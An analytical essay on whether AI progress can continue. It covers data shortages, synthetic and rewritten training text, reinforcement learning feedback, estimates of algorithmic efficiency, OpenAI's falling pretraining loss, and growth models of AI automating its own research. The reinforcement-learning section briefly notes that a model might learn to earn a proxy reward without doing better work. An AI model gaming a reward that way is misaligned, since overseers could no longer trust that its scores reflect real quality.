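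Recent results show no sign of a data shortage. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Before that, it had barely moved for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Running out of data could have explained the slow period, but not the faster improvement that followed. A forum comment suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and code is the kind of text that models can most easily generate and check for themselves, so the results might not reveal a shortage of good prose.

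### Stretching the stock

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. On a second pass, the model learns patterns it missed, but on later passes it increasingly learns the exact wording, which doesn't help with anything new. Returns usually fade after about four passes. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a model trained only on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens got worse after three passes.

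In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut one small model's loss from 3.88 to 3.42 with strong *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the network's connection strengths small and so discourages memorisation. Training the model on additional copies of the text with random tokens hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

Xu and colleagues also found that scarce data hurts large models more than small ones. The standard scaling law doesn't account for this, because its data term is the same for every model size. If the supply of data stops growing, developers could still enlarge their models. Villalobos and colleagues used the standard law to estimate that this could yield as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute, or about three years of growth at the recent rate, before levelling off. Xu and colleagues'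 finding comes from small models, but if it holds at larger scales, the gains will level off sooner.

Images and video add less than their volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues put the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, or about 1.4 million years of footage, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Models can learn from images and text together, and the two can reinforce each other. Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio could triple the usable data, but at 2.4-fold annual growth a tripling lasts 15 months. Including these sources, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available in 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The low end is below the 10^29 FLOP projected for runs that year, and the high end is 2,000 times above it. Private messages and closed social media might delay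 the shortage by another year and a half, but using them would severely harm privacy.

### Text that models write

Models can easily write enough text to train on. In 2024 OpenAI's systems reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But when developers train models on the unfiltered output of earlier models, generation after generation, their text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call *model collapse*.

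When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one human document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model that imitates people perfectly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and a successor trained only on those documents could not learn about it. Mixing in human text helps prevent this.

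Another safeguard is to have a model reword real documents instead of writing from scratch. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a rewriter with rewards for quality, faithfulness to the source, and covering what the main model had not yet learned. For example, it turned a sentence about the origin of the Delphi forecasting method into a question and answer. Training on the rewritten text made a limited corpus worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the original text did, without signs of collapse. If that gain held for the largest models, it would cover 17 to 23 months of dataset growth.

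A model can outperform the model that wrote part of its training data, at least on some kinds of text. Roberts and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 32% of its text rewritten by another model, using about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, though slightly worse on average. The best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in this one. However, this run used 50,000 times less compute than Grok 4, and earlier studies found clear limits. Models trained only on rephrased text did worse than models trained on natural text, and synthetic mathematics stopped helping at around 300 billion tokens.

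A lot depends on whether these methods work at full scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model design raised it 3.7-fold. They see no sign that the gains from data are about to stall, but expect that they would if synthetic data added little, because curating a fixed stock of data can improve it only to a limited extent.

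Agents' own work is a newer source of training data. A log of an agent's run includes the failed commands and repairs that a finished document leaves out, and developers can train new models to imitate the successful runs. If a run takes a million tokens, 300 million runs would contain as many tokens as the effective stock of human text. Training by imitation can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 recorded solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on the AIME competition rose from 7.7% to 14.8%, but its score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

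### From text to feedback

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of a corpus. A *training environment* combines a task, a place to attempt it and a check on the result. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that such methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Both claims can be true if feedback mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

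Automatic checks supply feedback quickly for code and mathematics. Experiments are much slower. In the time a three-month field trial takes, one computer running one-second tests could score nearly 8 million programs. Feedback on long projects is also slow, and it is often unclear which early decision caused the result.

Tasks that require judgment have no answer key. Developers can ask another model to grade the work, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that such graders undervalue expert human writing compared with fluent model prose. It concluded that training on their grades would teach a model to write worse.

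Researchers are looking for ways to apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers are hard to check. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing quality into an identification game with a known right answer, and its models improved at summaries and creative writing. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer, which raised a score on open-ended requests from 29.9 to 40.3. Each method rewards a stand-in for quality, so a stronger model might learn to earn the reward without doing better work. OpenAI is also extending reinforcement learning to tasks that are longer and harder to check, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

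### One bit after a million tokens

Even when a long task has a reliable check, the result carries little information. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how little in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries this many bits on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

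A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate it provides only 0.08 bits, so turning a fairly reliable agent into a highly reliable one is slow.

| Training signal | Tokens generated per signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, late in pretraining | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Pass or fail on a long reasoning problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
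| Pass or fail on a 90-minute software task | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

If token use grew in proportion to task length, a month-long task would take about 110 million tokens and still yield at most one bit of feedback. Partial credit for intermediate steps would help. Bits also vary enormously in value. Learning whether a repair worked is always relevant, while learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment is nearly worthless.

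*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a companion paper by Ord from November 2025, estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cost became prohibitive. The time horizon has since grown from about five hours to about a working week, but pretraining also improved, so this doesn't show that he was wrong about reinforcement learning.

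### Whether checkable skills transfer

If training models on checkable tasks also made them better at everything else, the shortage of other kinds of feedback would matter little. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning also did well outside it, while models trained to imitate worked solutions mostly did not. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern within mathematics. Imitation raised a small model's score on the MATH-500 test from 13% to 55%, partly by teaching it the expected answer format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%.

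In a more controlled comparison, Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the reward. Some copies learned from automatic answer checks, and others from a *reward model*, which predicts the responses people would prefer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
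|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised code scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. On the two conversation tests, it produced 45% and 71% of the gain from training on conversation directly. Surprisingly, conversation training improved mathematics about as much as mathematics training did. A thousand prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning on this small scale mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to the far larger runs at leading companies.

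An AI judge assigned the conversation scores, and it may share the reward model's biases. The gap on Arena-Hard persisted after a correction for length and formatting, so a shared bias toward those features does not fully explain it, but other shared biases could.

Transfer to more distant work is less certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained heavily on mathematics or code may still fail at scientific diagnosis, legal analysis or long-term planning. Ord points out that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Today's models start with much broader knowledge, though, and they have improved both at METR's judgment tasks and at freelance projects that people grade. But developers may have trained them directly on similar work, so those gains don't measure transfer.

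### What decades of progress would need

People won't write enough text to sustain fifty years of growth in pretraining. A training run at the electricity limit, about 5 × 10^33 operations, would need about 130 quadrillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. People upload 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year before any filtering, which at that rate would total 9 to 25 quadrillion over fifty years. Models would have to generate most of the rest or learn far more from each token.

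People show that learning from much less text is possible. A person who takes in 100,000 tokens a day would reach about 700 million in twenty years, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 20,000 times as many. People also learn from their senses and from acting in the world, so the comparison exaggerates how efficiently they learn from language.

With more computing power, developers can generate more mathematics problems, software tasks and simulations. For work that no program can grade, they would also need judges that recognise expert work and resist manipulation, as well as useful feedback partway through long projects. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. Automated laboratories could run thousands of experiments in parallel, but a crop trial would still take a growing season. In fields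 where simulations are poor, progress could therefore depend on the speed of experiments even if computing power kept growing.

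## Better algorithms and what recent training results show

Better methods reduce the need for both chips and text, so they could keep AI improving after the supply of either tightens. By most estimates, efficiency improves two- to threefold a year, but part of that gain seems to depend on growing compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements of pretraining loss, and researchers disagree about why OpenAI's has recently fallen so much faster.

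### Comparing old and new methods

Researchers estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and dividing the training compute an older method needs to reach it by the compute a newer method needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from image recognition, where by 2019 developers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore grew by an average factor of about 1.7 a year (44^(1/7)), so the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

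For language models, the chosen level is often a pretraining loss. Retraining hundreds of old models would be expensive, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* inferred the trend from the published results of 231 of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares that estimate with three others, converted here into gains per year:

| Comparison at fixed performance | Gain per year | Interval |
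|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 |
| Inference cost on graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| Pretraining compute, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | – |

A gain of 3.2 times a year compounds to more than 100,000-fold in a decade, while the lowest estimate compounds to about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference estimate and splits the rest equally among the others, for an average of 2.5 times a year. The range of two to six times in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a single 2024 study.

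The estimates disagree partly because compute and methods improved together. If newer models are also larger, a statistical fit can count gains from size as gains from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimate for language models by about a factor of ten over the whole period. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change the results by nearly a factor of ten.

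Estimates of progress also depend on how a study treats data. Patel and Han measured gains from better data and from better model design. If these gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold from 2019 to 2025, or 1.9 times a year. An experiment that changes the model but keeps the text fixed would miss the gains from data, which were the larger part. However, the effect of data is hard to measure because loss depends on which test text researchers use.

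### Leaders and followers

The price of matching an existing model's performance falls much faster than these rates. Tadepalli cites declines by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Cheaper hardware and price cuts explain part of this. Developers also spend extra compute training small models that are cheap to run, and they use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's output. A developer can therefore benefit from another developer's training run without paying for it.

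None of this helps the leader, who has no stronger model to copy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore measures progress both by the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability and by the rise in ability at a fixed compute budget. The second is the better guide to the frontier. According to Tadepalli, the paper's figures imply that software accounts for 52% of the growth in ability and compute for the rest. A separate analysis of METR's time horizons attributes 46% to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. On either figure, a leader whose compute stopped growing would progress about half as fast, even if its methods kept improving at the same rate.

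*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found less improvement at fixed compute. It used results from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, a line fitted to earlier models still fit the best later models well. Only mathematical reasoning showed a steady advance. If the best attainable score barely moves while typical scores rise, most of the measured gain comes from developers adopting practices that the best developers already used.

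Companies also differ in efficiency at any one time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. With efficiency gains of 2.7 times a year, a fivefold gap would represent 19 months of progress. OpenAI did not make that progress in the month between the two releases, so a trend drawn through successive releases from different companies can make a difference between companies look like a change over time.

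### Gains that grow with scale

To find out which inventions produced the historical gains, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and tested its components one at a time against older versions. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data and other inventions included, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold.

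Testing at several sizes accounted for much of the difference. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the Transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 2017 compute levels gives a 77-fold gap.

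At about 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies efficiency by 352. DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and data multiplies it by another 3.7, and everything else in the study by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of those doublings. A small laboratory working at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20 times from the same decade of research, less than it gained from better chips.

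The exact figures are uncertain. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope of either curve changes the result greatly. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930 times, about double the current figure. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much better supported than the figure of 352.

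Evidence from later models is compatible with this account but doesn't test it well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) checked whether scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had become more responsive to compute since 2022–2023. All the estimates showed an increase, including one of about a fifth in the first later period, but none was statistically significant. Developers had already adopted Transformers and DeepMind's correction by then, so Gundlach and colleagues would also predict roughly no change.

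The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. It cites an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, but with much higher inference costs. That would make reasoning another large change after a long period of small ones.

### What happens if compute growth slows

If a method's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All use a *mixture of experts*, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

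The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1 times a year. Since 4.1^0.35 is about 1.63, the advantage over an LSTM rises with roughly the 0.35 power of compute. The same relationship gives much slower growth when compute slows:

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency relative to an LSTM | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 1.63 times | 6.7 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |
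| None | None | None |

If spending levelled off while chips kept improving at their recent rate, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency would still grow by 63% a year would project effective compute growing by a factor of 1.5 × 1.63 = 2.4 a year. Over ten years, that projection gives a 7,600-fold increase, when the actual increase would be about 240-fold. Forecasts that treat compute and algorithms as independent sources of growth therefore overestimate growth in effective compute when chips or electricity run short.

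Slower compute growth could also delay new inventions. A method that works well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even do worse than the existing method, and a laboratory short of compute might never run the larger test needed to see its value.

The table covers only gains from existing methods. New methods would add to those gains, and some useful inventions also work on small models. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data appeared in small training runs, so at least that gain did not require frontier compute. A slowdown in compute would therefore reduce algorithmic progress without ending it. The remaining progress would depend on how often researchers found something as good as the Transformer, and one such discovery in a decade is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

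### OpenAI's loss since 2022

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the *log-perplexity* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is another way of stating pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in the sample, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

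Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for limits that companies could adopt together. Two news summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), give some of his figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
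|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 multiplies the model's probability for the whole passage by e^23, or about 10 billion.

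Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published models, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Other reasonable fits put the recent decline at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If compute grows steadily and methods don't change, a scaling law predicts that the decline will slow.

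The change from 0.76 to 0.70 that OpenAI expects next would take less than five months at the recent rate and nearly three years at the old one.

Some of the break could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz suggests that the figures may not correct for the new *tokenizer* (the program that divides text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so an equally good model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide roughly two years of decline at the old rate, make the period before 2026 look too flat, and exaggerate the change that followed. The test sample is also small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a steep fall among models released in 2026, unless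 OpenAI changed it again.

The curve also reflects decisions about model size. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could have shown a lower loss in 2025 if it had kept releasing models that large. Measuring how much methods have improved would require knowing each model's training compute as well as its loss.

### A research speed-up or a recovery

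Better training methods are the most direct explanation for the faster decline. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That forecast is about future advances, so it doesn't establish what caused the decline so far.

AI systems may have helped produce the better methods. METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Even if the same were true at OpenAI, a doubling would be much too small to explain a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls.

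gw thinks the break is mostly a recovery from OpenAI's two years of failure to scale up pretraining, which had left the company with a backlog of research improvements and spare chips. In about March 2026, OpenAI completed a new base model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated ideas and unused compute in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one large training run, which usually takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks any alternative needs to explain the break better.

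Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to the recovery explanation. According to Techkoll, METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference is expected if much of OpenAI's change was a recovery from a stall. However, the companies used different test data, so the slopes are not directly comparable. Recovery alone also doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster.

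The rise in Anthropic's capability scores may have another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the ECI's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. The later speed-up could therefore have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, not because of coding agents. That would weaken the case that AI assistance caused the rise in capability scores, but it would not explain the fall in loss, which reinforcement learning barely affects.

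Recovery probably accounts for much of the size of OpenAI's break, and better methods and AI assistance account for an unknown share. The next year of results should help to separate these causes. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. If 2026 was mainly a recovery, the decline should slow towards that average once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute, and moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a little over a year. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, a backlog becomes a much less convincing explanation.

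### Why loss and ability can diverge

Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so models with similar losses can differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149. Much of this 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. The gain is almost as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and at roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon, it corresponds to more than four doublings.

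Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss. Written-out reasoning doesn't lower the published loss either, because the model can't work through a problem before predicting the next token in the test. Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens in a program are routine, so a model could predict them slightly better without becoming more likely to notice the one line that contains a bug.

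The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break. According to Techkoll, Kinniment and two METR colleagues suggest in a note of 5 December that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use extra output tokens. Models can write at length before answering in both indexes, so either skill can raise a score. If OpenAI first improved mainly by making better use of long outputs, and later by improving the base model, the indexes could rise smoothly even though the loss suddenly began to fall faster.

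METR presents the idea as a hypothesis that has had less review than its formal reports. It requires a coincidence, since gains from longer reasoning would have to slow at about the time pretraining improved. That might plausibly happen because a company has limited researchers and chips, so moving them to pretraining leaves fewer for reinforcement learning, which Ord expected to become more expensive for each further gain anyway. The capability indexes may also be too noisy to show a recent break in the trend, especially when the best models already score near the maximum on the available tests.

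If gains from reasoning have slowed, the faster fall in loss may only be keeping overall progress on its existing path. If the indexes are missing an acceleration, harder tests should reveal it, and forecasts based on the ECI trend will prove too slow. A lower loss may also mainly make later reinforcement learning more productive, in which case part of the benefit would appear only after developers have trained new agents on the better base models.

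## AI that does AI research

AI systems may already account for part of the faster progress of 2026, and if they do, each advance can speed up the next. Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and check training runs. This work leads to better training methods and then to a better model, which the company uses in the next round of research. The loop can run quickly because a company can use an improved model internally as soon as training ends, whereas a better chip takes years to reach data centres.

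In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Full automation of research would not guarantee one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the feedback loop of AI improving AI can still fade if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short.

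Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 a model needs for a day's research work. It assumes that AI as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would leave no capacity for its customers.

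### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation describe the loop with this equation:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the quality of AI software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 74%, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a constant research staff adds the same amount to A every year, so A grows by a smaller percentage each year. Companies have therefore had to keep expanding their research to keep progress exponential.

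Once AI does all the research, R can grow in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, where k is a new constant:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, a λ of 1.2 makes each doubling take 0.87 times as long as the one before, and a λ of 0.8 makes it take 1.15 times as long. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the current doubling time of training efficiency from software alone. Starting from there:

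| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 7.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 15.7 months |
| All ten, a thousandfold gain | 2.2 years | 7.6 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 35 months. The equation must fail before then, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The equation can indicate whether progress would speed up after full automation, but not where the speed-up would end.

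### How fast ideas get harder to find

Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the *returns to research effort*, or r. Progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1. When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate r from historical data.

Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom both papers cite, found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research effort to sustain the same rate of progress. This supports a positive β but doesn't rule out acceleration in AI, because better AI software, unlike better seeds, can supply more researchers for its own field.

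For AI itself, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. However, the evidence for these figures is weak. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

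A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, even though some of their work would presumably be duplicated. Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that λ can't exceed 1. The high estimate probably credits researchers with gains that came from growing compute, a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress after full automation would be almost exactly exponential. Correcting other omissions would raise r, since most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

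Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They take a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency and assume that research effort, which includes experimental compute as well as staff, also tripled each year. Keeping that growth in effort and substituting the other efficiency estimates they list gives very different answers:

| Estimate of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
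| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, their main figure | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The historical record therefore can't show whether the loop would speed up or fade. The answer depends on which improvements count as software progress and how much of that progress would have happened without growth in compute.

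### Experiments need chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more thought, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the available compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Explosive growth would then require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could cause it, which Whitfill and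 Wu consider implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a leading model, experiments have become more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

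Neither figure deserves much weight. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and its headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction does not affect σ, but keeping it constant implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

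One reply is that small experiments can replace large ones, as they did when researchers derived scaling laws from small models. This would keep the loop going only if small experiments kept getting better at predicting full-size results. A company that learns to test ideas at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. More efficient training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for leading models in the same proportion.

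Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the biggest historical gains appear only at large scale, which strengthens the case for a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Compute was growing rapidly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suit large training runs and little reason to look for ones that suit a fixed budget. If chips became scarce, researchers might find other kinds of improvement.

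An intermediate assumption is that labour and compute both matter, but neither caps progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour then makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times makes it 13 times as fast. The feedback is weaker than in the original equation. If Ho and Whitfill's λ of 1.40 reflects researchers and compute growing together, the part due to labour would be 0.55 × 1.40 = 0.77. That is below their β, so each doubling would take 18% longer than the last.

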